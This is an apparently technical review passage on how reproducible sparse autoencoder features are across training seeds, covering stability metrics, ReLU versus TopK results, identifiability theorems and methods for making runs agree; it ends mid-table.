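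Longer training makes dictionaries from different seeds agree more, up to a point. Lim and colleagues found that stability followed an S-shaped curve over training at k = 64 and k = 128. They labelled a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had none. At k = 64, 15% of these labelled features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. For this kind of SAE, more training would probably make some in-between features stable but would not eliminate the unstable group.

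Agreement also varies by layer. In GPT-2 it improves with depth. With 16,384 latents, the unstable share falls from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Gemma 2 2B shows a similar decline, from 4% to under 1%, but some of the Pythia results differ. For MLP outputs in Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one. A library that covers a whole model will probably be more repeatable at some layers than at others, so a figure measured at one layer may not apply to the rest.

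Features that fire very rarely match much less closely than those that fire very often. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often they fired. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for pairs that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for pairs that fired more than about 26,700 times per million. But these groups contained only 127 and 33 of the more than 16,000 pairs. The largest group, with about 10,000 pairs, averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so features that fire about equally often can still differ a lot in how well they match.

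In Paulo and Belrose's results, a very low firing frequency was a useful sign that a latent would lack counterparts in other runs, but frequency was a poor guide for the rest. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other runs, and those that fired least often had none. In between, many unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent with a counterpart in every run.

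### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to find out which features are stable is too expensive for most projects. Lim and colleagues tested whether one run is enough. For each feature they computed six statistics:

- how often it fires
- how strongly it fires on average
- how much the reconstruction error rises when it is removed
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias
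- its "neighbor crowding", the average cosine between its decoder vector and the ten nearest ones in the same dictionary

A logistic regression classifier trained to separate stable features from unstable ones had an AUROC of 0.869, which means it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. Neighbor crowding was the best single predictor, at 0.816, while firing frequency alone gives 0.610.

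Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find the isolated features, while a crowded region could be divided up in many ways.

Crowding might only appear to help, because a feature with many close neighbours has more chances to pass the 0.7 threshold by matching the wrong one. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the features fired. The activations of a stable feature and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. The agreement was even higher in crowded regions. The matches therefore appear to be real, although nobody has explained why crowding helps.

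The classifier also works on models it was not trained on. Trained on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, where a classifier trained on that model's own features scored 0.831. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2's own features, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's range. Without the rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. Training length also matters, since a classifier trained on SAEs at 50 million tokens scored only 0.697 on the same SAEs at 1 billion tokens.

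This gives the owner of a library an easy way to flag doubtful entries. However, the classifier's data included only features that matched in all the other runs or in none, which leaves out the ambiguous cases. The data also excluded features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, so the classifier's accuracy on rare features is unknown.

A feature's label also helps predict whether the feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues showed GPT-5 a set of 100 examples sorted into two unnamed groups, then gave it the labels of 50 stable and 50 unstable features. It assigned 88% of them to the right group without seeing any activations or weights.

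### Whether ReLU SAEs are more repeatable than TopK SAEs

In the first results on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds to reproduce the model's activations learned similar features (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*). Features differed much more between seeds when the SAEs were trained to reproduce the model's output probabilities instead. Adding a penalty for changing the activations in later layers made those SAEs learn similar features across seeds too.

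Paulo and Belrose, who put the shared fraction in this and other early work on GPT-2 at over 90%, then compared SAE types on the same model. They found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on layer 7 of GPT-2, using 16,384 latents throughout:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
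|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Song and colleagues found the reverse. Of the seven dictionary types they tested, TopK had the highest average cosine similarity on both models and ReLU had the lowest. TopK averaged 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, while ReLU averaged 0.47 and 0.57.

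The ReLU dictionaries in the two studies must have differed in how repeatable they were, because the choice of metric can't explain the gap. If, as the first row of the table implies, 81% of latents have a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of runs, the average cosine must be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.54, even if all the other latents score zero. Song and colleagues measured only 0.47 on Pythia-160M.

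The choice of settings doesn't explain much of the difference either. Song and colleagues picked the most repeatable setting for each type, which on Pythia-160M meant the smallest k they tried for TopK and the strongest sparsity penalty they tried for ReLU. An even stronger penalty might have raised the ReLU score. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the best ReLU setting was in the middle of the range, and ReLU still came last. Picking the best setting probably makes TopK look more repeatable than it is at ordinary values of k, but ReLU had the same advantage.

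Dead and rarely firing latents are a better explanation. Once a latent stops firing, it receives little or no training signal, so nothing makes its direction match one from another run. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more such latents than their TopK SAEs, and that these lowered the average agreement. If the live ReLU latents on Pythia-160M agreed as well as the TopK ones, about half of the dictionary would have to be dead to lower the average to 0.47.

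That is a lot of dead latents, but it has happened elsewhere. In one of the ReLU SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2, only about 26,000 of 46,080 latents were alive. In the ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, only 0.3% to 0.6% of latents counted as unstable. Dead latents should count as unstable, so these SAEs can have had hardly any. Their training included an extra loss term that revives dead latents.

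Roughly half of ReLU's stability advantage over TopK on GPT-2 disappears when both types of SAE reconstruct about equally well. With about 60 active latents, the stable share was 29 points higher for ReLU than for TopK, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance. When the two SAEs explained nearly equal variance, the gap was about 14 points, but ReLU needed 91 active latents, compared with 32 for TopK.

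On artificial data, whether TopK or ReLU does better also depends on the setting. Song and colleagues built data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions, and TopK recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used 768 dimensions and thousands of features. With 3,072 features, both types scored 0.98. With 6,144, ReLU scored 0.97 and TopK 0.81, and with 9,216, ReLU scored 0.78 and TopK 0.23. These scores measure recovery of the true features, not agreement between seeds, but the two were closely correlated in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

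The evidence suggests that ReLU SAEs are more repeatable than TopK SAEs when most of their latents are alive, and that dead latents can reverse the ranking. Song and colleagues could test this by rescoring their dictionaries with only the live latents. For someone building a library, JumpReLU may be the better compromise. On GPT-2, JumpReLU with 93 active latents explained as much variance as TopK with 80, and 60% of its features were stable, compared with 50% for TopK. But its repeatability varies between settings. Song and colleagues measured scores of 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B.

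### Whether the unstable features matter

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a library could drop unstable features, those that fail to reappear, without losing anything useful. They removed features from an SAE's reconstruction and measured the damage. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing a large number of unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised GPT-2's next-token loss only modestly. Removing far fewer stable features did much more damage.

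The unstable features also tend to be less interesting. Many respond to fragments of spelling, such as words that begin with "wr" or "Tro". The word "substring" appears in 39% of their labels but in only 11% of stable features' labels. Stable features more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or topics, and "phrase" appears in 32% of their labels, compared with 4% for unstable features. These percentages include only labels that scored above 0.7 in detection.

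Paulo and Belrose also found that latents with counterparts in more runs had better labels on average, but many latents that appeared in only one run had good labels too. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in detection. Its closest match in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. This is another pair they chose for contrast, but it shows that a single run can miss a feature that people would want in a library.

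Unstable features may also contribute more to reconstruction than the removal test suggests. When Gerasimov and colleagues briefly trained an SAE assembled from features found in many runs, some of those features shifted towards directions that reappear less often. Training would favour such directions only if they helped to reconstruct the activations. Unstable features may also preserve information collectively, even though each one is hard to reproduce, because together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run.

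The removal test's most serious limitation is that it averages over ordinary web text. Suppose a feature fires once in a million tokens, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 5 nats, enough to make the correct next token about 150 times less likely. The average loss would rise by only 0.000005 nats, too little for any such test to detect. Yet a feature that fires only when a model is asked to help with a weapon, or when it is deceiving someone, might be about that rare in ordinary text. The test shows that unstable features contribute little to typical predictions, but not that they are safe to ignore.

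Agreement is also weakest for rare features, as the frequency results of Song and colleagues show. They warn, though they did not measure this, that features for minority groups, low-resource languages and infrequent behaviours may be less consistent between runs, and that researchers might therefore overlook them.

None of these seed studies checked how often safety-relevant features in particular reappear. The indirect evidence is mixed. A feature for deception or fraud would probably respond to meaning rather than spelling, which is typical of stable features, but it would also be rare, which is typical of poorly matched ones. To test this directly, researchers could list such features in one dictionary, train more SAEs with new seeds, and look for counterparts using text that triggers the features.

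The answer affects how much one can conclude from a feature's absence. If a feature has a 75% chance of appearing in any given run, at least one of two independent dictionaries will include it 94% of the time. If the chance is only 5%, it takes 45 dictionaries to have a 90% chance of finding the feature at least once. Someone who searches a single dictionary for a deception feature and finds none can't tell whether the model lacks the feature or the dictionary missed it.

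## Why equally good training runs choose different features

Two SAEs can fit the same activations equally well and still have no features in common. Suppose that part of a model's activity is spread evenly in every direction around the centre of a plane. One training run learns three decoder vectors in this plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees.

With either set, every point lies between two neighbouring vectors (or on one of them), and adding the right non-negative amount of each rebuilds the point exactly. Writing v(θ) for the unit vector at angle θ, the two dictionaries rebuild the point at 30 degrees and distance 1 as

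1.155 · v(0°) + 0.577 · v(120°)  and  1.155 · v(60°) + 0.577 · v(300°)

Both codes use two latents, and in both the activations add up to 1.73. At other points one dictionary or the other has the smaller total, but the average L1 penalty over the whole plane is the same for both. A standard encoder, which is linear above its threshold, can only approximate these coefficients. But the second dictionary is the first rotated by 60 degrees, so if the data fill the plane evenly, the lowest error an encoder can reach is the same for both.

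Each vector in the first set has a cosine of 0.5 with two vectors in the second and −1 with the third. By the usual threshold of 0.7, the runs share no features. PW-MCC would give them a perfect score of 1, but only because it ignores sign. The two runs found the same plane but different features within it. Any other rotation would fit equally well, so the starting weights determine which dictionary a run learns.

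The tie disappears if the activity lies only along three rays, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The first dictionary then needs one active latent per point, while the second needs two and incurs twice the L1 penalty. The L1 penalty can therefore select one dictionary only if the data are sparse in a way that favours it.

### When sparsity makes the dictionary unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when only one dictionary can fit the data. They assume that every data point combines at most k of the m columns in a fixed dictionary. They also assume the spark condition, under which two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same vector. This is equivalent to requiring that any 2k columns be linearly independent.

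The three vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees fail this condition for k = 2. Adding the first two gives the unit vector at 60 degrees, and so does multiplying the third by −1. (The theorem allows negative coefficients.)

If a dictionary meets the condition, there is a set of

N = k · C(m, k)²

codes that pins it down, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k columns out of m. Any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the resulting data exactly, with codes that are just as sparse, must be the original one with its columns reordered and rescaled. Song and colleagues, who adapt this theorem to TopK SAEs, call these codes a witness set. For 16 latents and k = 3, there are 560 possible combinations, so the witness set has 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes.

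The proof is easiest to follow for k = 1, where every data point is a multiple of one column. A second dictionary must also rebuild each point from a single column. It can't use the same column for points that came from two different original columns, because those points would then be parallel, which the spark condition rules out. The columns of the two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

For larger k, the proof compares subspaces. Each combination of k columns has enough data points that at least k of them must also share a combination in the second dictionary. Those k points span the subspace of the original combination, so the second combination must span the same subspace. The proof then finds individual columns by intersecting these subspaces. If features 1 and 2 span one plane and features 1 and 3 span another, the planes meet in the line of feature 1. A feature can be identified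 this way because it occurs in more than one combination. The features in the evenly filled plane can't be, because there is no second plane to intersect with the first.

Hillar and Sommer show that a much smaller sample can be enough. For a given dictionary, k + 1 random codes from each combination suffice with probability one, or 2,240 codes in the example with 16 latents. Song and colleagues used 50,000 samples, about 89 per combination, in the experiment where TopK SAEs recovered the known features almost perfectly.

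### Why the guarantee does not cover trained SAEs

Song and colleagues list three conditions under which the theorem would apply to a TopK SAE:

- each code has exactly k active latents
- the reconstruction error is close to zero on data that include a witness set
- decoding a sparse code and encoding the result returns roughly the same code

A TopK SAE meets the first condition by design, and researchers can test the third approximately. The second is the main obstacle. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, but the TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Researchers also can't check whether real activations include a witness set, because the true codes are unknown.

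The bounds also require far more data than anyone could collect. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations of active latents, and even the smaller bound requires several samples of each. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on about a billion tokens. The bounds give a sufficient amount of data, which may not be the minimum, so real SAEs might manage with far less, but there is no guarantee that they will.

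Even with enough data, the theorem only rules out a second perfect solution and doesn't show that training will find the first. Hillar and Sommer leave this question open, because gradient descent on this kind of problem can stop at many different solutions. Two runs might therefore stop at different imperfect dictionaries.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) also point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a dictionary often needs one latent for a direction and another for its opposite, because an SAE latent cannot be negative. Such a pair violates the spark condition, since one vector is the other multiplied by −1. It is therefore unclear how far results for dictionaries with signed coefficients apply to standard SAEs.

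### Too many latents, too few, or both at once

The theorem also assumes that the dictionary is the right size. Song and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't, using artificial data with eight features active in each sample. They first gave TopK SAEs 160 latents each to represent 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but SAEs trained from different seeds matched each other with an average cosine of only 0.77.

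They attribute this gap to selection ambiguity: when several latents could each represent the same feature, different runs can select different ones. The scoring also contributes, because recovery counts only the 80 latents that best match the 80 true features, while agreement counts all 160. The spare latents can therefore lower agreement without affecting recovery.

With 80 latents for 800 true features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. An SAE this small has to leave out or merge most features, and different runs can make different choices. The two experiments used different numbers of true features, so they don't show which kind of mismatch is worse.

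In real text, some concepts are far more common than others. To imitate this, Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into ten clusters of 80, with the nth cluster occurring in proportion to 1/n. The SAE had 80 latents, and the number assigned to a cluster grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common cluster would get about 36 latents for its 80 features and the rarest about two, compared with about 27 and three if latents were assigned in direct proportion to frequency.

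A single dictionary can therefore have more latents than it needs for common concepts, which leads to selection ambiguity, and too few for rare ones. In a larger simulation, with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, the features that fired more often matched more closely between runs. Real dictionaries show the same pattern. This may help explain why widening a dictionary has mixed effects on agreement. Extra latents could make some rare features repeatable while giving common ones more ways to vary.

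### Unstable features within a stable subspace

The evenly filled plane suggests a test for real SAEs. If unstable features are different choices of direction within the same region, that region should reappear from run to run even though the features don't. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this in their GPT-2 dictionaries by measuring the effective rank of the unstable decoder vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions they spread over. They computed

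effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the ith singular value of the matrix of decoder vectors, divided by the sum of all of them. Vectors spread evenly over r perpendicular directions have an effective rank of r.

Unstable features had an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the model's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500 dimensions, depending on how strictly the researchers defined instability. Equally large sets of stable features had an effective rank of about 80%, or about 620 dimensions. The difference is clear, but the unstable features still occupy far more than the two dimensions of a plane.

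The region occupied by the unstable features does reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as that run's own main directions did. Some overlap is inevitable in such a large region, since 500 random dimensions out of 768 would capture 65% of a typical vector's squared length. The comparison is stronger evidence when it uses only a few main directions, because chance then accounts for much less of the overlap.

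A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a classifier to identify a run's unstable features from their decoder vectors alone, then applied it to a different run. It did almost as well there as on the first run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable features it finds with the share of flagged features that are actually unstable, levelled off at about 0.7 on both runs. Unstable vectors thus have something in common across seeds, even when no individual vector has a counterpart.

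Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability by building artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and placed another 20 in a single plane, then trained TopK SAEs on sums of eight features at a time. The 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, and their learned versions matched the true features poorly. The vectors learned for the plane still overlapped between seeds much more than chance would predict, which shows that the SAEs had found the plane.

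The SAE had not used all the information in the data about those 20 individual features. The researchers selected samples in which exactly one unstable latent fired, added the SAE's reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the results. The cluster centres matched the true features considerably better than the SAE's own vectors did. However, this method requires knowing how many features to look for. When the researchers fixed the improved vectors in place and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not increase, so the training objective did not favour the true features.

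Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one way instability can arise and do not claim that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model. The capacity account could explain some of the same cases. Rare features that compete for too few latents might also lie in a restricted part of the space, in which case measuring effective rank would not distinguish the two causes.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

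Language models do represent some concepts in more than one dimension. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, activations for the days of the week form a loop, and those for colours form a bowl-shaped surface that varies with hue and lightness. Years, ages and temperatures form smooth shapes too. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" points to the centre of the "Thursday" points, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the model appears to use these shapes. The paper calls them manifolds but cautions that they may not meet the strict mathematical definition.

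Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole curve, and their strengths vary from point to point. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. Dilution lies in between, with many overlapping latents firing at each point. On artificial data made from circles, spheres, spirals and other known shapes, TopK SAEs moved from shattering to capture to dilution as k increased.

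In Llama, five types of SAE mostly showed dilution. Reconstructing a shape well took many more latents than the shape had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents for the final digit, each of which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

A curve can be divided in many equally good ways. One run might have a latent for 1980 to 1989 and another for 1985 to 1994. Both labels would be accurate, but neither latent would be a good replacement for the other. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the instability between seeds. But their experiments compare types of SAE rather than seeds, so this link is an inference. The explanation also doesn't obviously fit the unstable features in GPT-2, because many of them respond to fragments of spelling, and nobody has shown that such fragments lie on a smooth shape as years do.

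If the account is right, matching decoder vectors one at a time is the wrong way to compare such concepts, because latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by whether they tend to fire together or exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one they hadn't looked for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. Researchers could still apply it to two seeds and compare the shapes that the groups trace out. Finding the same shapes in both seeds, even where individual latents differ, would directly support the account.

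### Latents that split and combine as dictionaries grow

Even if every run at one size produced the same dictionary, a larger SAE could produce a different one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features cannot be broken down further. It compares eight SAEs trained on GPT-2, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

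The smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smallest SAE have cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. When it fires, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.589, about twice the 0.293 rise in the larger one.

The larger dictionaries had a different problem. Their latents often combined simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent, with two active for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for every combination, so that only one is active. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and equally strong, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The SAE reduces its sparsity penalty by learning "blue square", even though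 it has learned nothing new about the model.

The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 vectors in a GPT-2 dictionary using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The vector for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents labelled scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size as the meta-SAE.

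This does not conclusively show that the large SAE's latents are combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, which leaves much of a typical latent unexplained by its parts. Related concepts may also have similar directions without one being made from the other. For example, a model could have a distinct feature for Einstein that points partly towards "scientist" simply because the two are useful in similar contexts.

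These experiments varied the dictionary's size, not its seed, but the same trade-off could also cause differences between seeds. If an SAE has room for only some useful combinations, different starting weights could lead to different selections.

### When the dictionary is stable but the codes are not

The explanations so far concern which decoder vectors a run learns. Nelson and colleagues prove that a fixed dictionary does not always determine which latents fire. In a simple case of their construction, four unit vectors lie in a plane:

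| Latent | Direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (0.894, 0.447) |
| 4 | (0.447, 0.894) |

To rebuild the point (1, 1), an SAE can activate latents 1 and 2 at strength 1 each, or latents 3 and 4 at about 0.745 each. Both codes are exact and use two latents, but they share none. A ReLU SAE would have a lower loss with the second code, because its total activation is lower, but a TopK SAE's loss is the same for both. Two TopK SAEs could therefore have identical decoders and still activate different latents on the same text.

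The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and trained SAEs may not resemble them. To see how unstable codes are in practice, Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token. The matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.813, close to the roughly 0.80 that Song and colleagues report for TopK SAEs on language models. But for a typical token, the sets of active latents had an overlap of 0.398 (the number in both sets divided by the number in either), which means about 23 of the 40 were shared. On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine was 0.836 and the overlap was 0.519.

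Part of this disagreement must come from the dictionaries, since an average cosine of 0.813 is compatible with many poor matches. The encoder could also contribute, because a single linear map may be too simple to find the best code. Nelson and colleagues checked this by replacing the encoder with a slower algorithm that picks latents one at a time, choosing whichever best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. The overlap on Pythia fell to 0.350. The more thorough search didn't make the codes more consistent, which suggests that many activations have several good codes.

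Codes are unique when the latents that fire together are distinct enough. The usual way to express this is the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, where D is the dictionary. With a small δ, no combination of latents can nearly cancel out or greatly reinforce itself. The four vectors in the table fail completely. Subtracting one code for (1, 1) from the other gives a nonzero z with Dz = 0, which forces δ to be at least 1.

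Checking this property for every combination is impossible, because there are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 latents out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate version that covers only latents that fire. For any two inputs, the inequality must hold for every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct the activations closely, their dictionaries and codes must nearly match, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

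The proof also requires varied codes. Each latent must occur in different combinations with other latents, much as in Hillar and Sommer's argument, and the strengths of latents that fire together must vary enough. While formalizing the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from GPT-6 Astra, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about strengths was too weak. They replaced it with a stronger one, and the result still holds. The variety requirement covers only combinations seen in the data, so the proof offers no guarantee for a different kind of text.

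Unstable codes matter as much as unstable directions for a feature library, because a decoder vector that reappears exactly could still need a new label and a new probe.

### Whether a model has one true set of features

About half of the features in the GPT-2 experiments came back in nearly every run, which would be hard to explain if every dictionary divided up the activations arbitrarily. This is evidence for the view that there is a true set of features to find. The uniqueness theorems show how such agreement could arise, because only one direction fits a feature that occurs with enough different other features. On this view, unstable features are mostly failures to recover that set, caused by dictionaries of the wrong size, too little data or an encoder that is too simple.

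However, the simulations that support this view are built from a list of true features, so they can't show whether a language model has one. The subspace results are also compatible with either answer. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the plane contained 20 real features that the SAEs failed to separate, but an evenly filled plane with no special directions would also produce unstable latents. Their clustering method might help distinguish these cases in a real model. Tight clusters would suggest separate features, while an even spread would suggest that the subspace itself is the natural unit.

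Bhalla and colleagues favour the second possibility for many concepts. They treat the loop of weekdays as the real object and the latents that cover it as partly a matter of convention, so two different dictionaries can both be valid. Nelson and colleagues argue that if a model has a true mechanism, two SAEs that find different mechanisms cannot both be right. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because two dictionaries can divide the loop differently and still describe exactly the same loop. The dictionaries conflict only if someone claims that the individual latents are the parts the model computes with.

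*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* leaves open whether canonical units exist and recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Its results are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will find them, but it covers only two models and no very large dictionaries.

Activations alone may also not give a complete answer. Suppose the next layer of a model responds only to the directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in an evenly filled plane. Both dictionaries described at the start would still fit the activations equally well, but only the first would describe what the model does with them. Choosing between them would require looking at the later layers as well. Even then, training may not be repeatable, because the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained only to reproduce GPT-2's output differed more between seeds than those trained to reproduce its activations.

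## Training methods that make dictionaries more repeatable

When several dictionaries fit the same activations equally well, separate training runs will agree only if something leads them to the same one. Researchers have tried restricting the directions a decoder can learn, changing the loss, replacing the encoder, choosing different training text, and combining several runs. Most of these methods raise agreement but have drawbacks, and making runs agree doesn't necessarily make their dictionaries correct.

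### Restricting the directions

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build every decoder vector out of the data:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is a decoder vector. Each row of C is a typical activation, found by sorting all the activations into 32,000 clusters and averaging each cluster. The rows of W hold non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every row of WC is a weighted average of typical activations. It therefore lies in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Λ is a correction of limited length. Training adjusts W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

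On the vision model DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs rose from 0.542 for a TopK SAE to 0.927, while explained variance only fell from 89.5% to 89.3%.

The reason the method works is less clear. Fel and colleagues credit the hull, which they expect to exclude directions unrelated to the data. But they first standardise the activations, which normally makes the average activation zero. The hull then surrounds the origin and contains a short vector in every direction the data span, so the hull alone would not exclude any of these directions.

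The starting point may matter as much. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so the initial decoder vectors are the first rows of C. Two runs with the same clusters would start with the same decoder whatever their seeds, much like the SAEs in Gemma Scope. Repeating the clustering with a new seed for each run would show how much of the gain in repeatability remains.

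The method may not carry over to language models either. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations but could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Changing the loss

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

The decoder vectors have a fixed length of one, so the penalty only shrinks the encoder. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the fraction of live latents that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%.

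However, the penalty also killed most latents, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 alive at k = 40. The number of repeatable features may therefore have only roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). The paper suggests that a smaller SAE without the penalty would probably learn largely the same features, but leaves that comparison to future work.

The reported success rate of steering was also higher with the penalty, at 13.0% of trials compared with 6.3% without it. But the 13.0% leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE, because they had no valid label. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 8.0%.

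Another approach gives latents different roles according to their position in the dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activations from its full dictionary and also from only the latents before each of a few cut-offs. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) extend this to every possible cut-off. They prove that if the data have a unique sparse dictionary, the best solution under this loss recovers it with the most frequent features first.

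On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 latents, the leading features of these ordered SAEs agreed better between seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs. The later features agreed much less well, which made the overall average lower. The ordered SAE lost its advantage over one Matryoshka version once the average covered somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. On Pythia-70M this happened at about 128. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse and took more compute to train. They might suit someone who needs only the most common features, but they don't help with rare ones, where agreement is already weakest.

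Gerasimov and colleagues got a clearer gain on GPT-2 with HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. With 64 active latents, 71.6% of its features were stable, compared with 52.2% for TopK, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. A TopK SAE with k between 32 and 48 fits about as well as HierarchicalTopK does with 64, and 56% to 62% of its features are stable, so the poorer fit explains only part of the gain. They also tried weighting errors more heavily along directions in which activations vary little, which reduced the share of unstable features but greatly lowered explained variance.

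Marks, Paren and colleagues proposed an earlier method, mutual feature regularisation, in 2024. It trains several SAEs side by side and encourages them to learn similar features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* explains that the method was based on the idea that features found in several runs are more likely to reflect something real in the input. But because training pushes the SAEs towards each other, their agreement is not independent evidence. A fairer test would train two separate groups of SAEs and compare them.

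### Changing the encoder

Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE to get what they call an identifiable SAE:

- **Signed activations.** The sparsity rule keeps the k values furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. One latent can then represent both a direction and its opposite.
- **An overlap penalty.** For each input, they take the 2k latents with the largest values, active or not, and penalise similarity between their decoder vectors. For unit vectors, the penalty equals (1/2k) Σ cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ), summed over all ordered pairs of different latents in the set. It is zero if the vectors are all perpendicular, and keeping it low makes it harder for two different codes to give the same reconstruction.
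- **A multistep encoder.** The encoder computes the code five times, each time using the previous attempt to correct it.

They added the changes one at a time. On Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents and k = 40, the results were:

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average matched cosine | Overlap of active latents |
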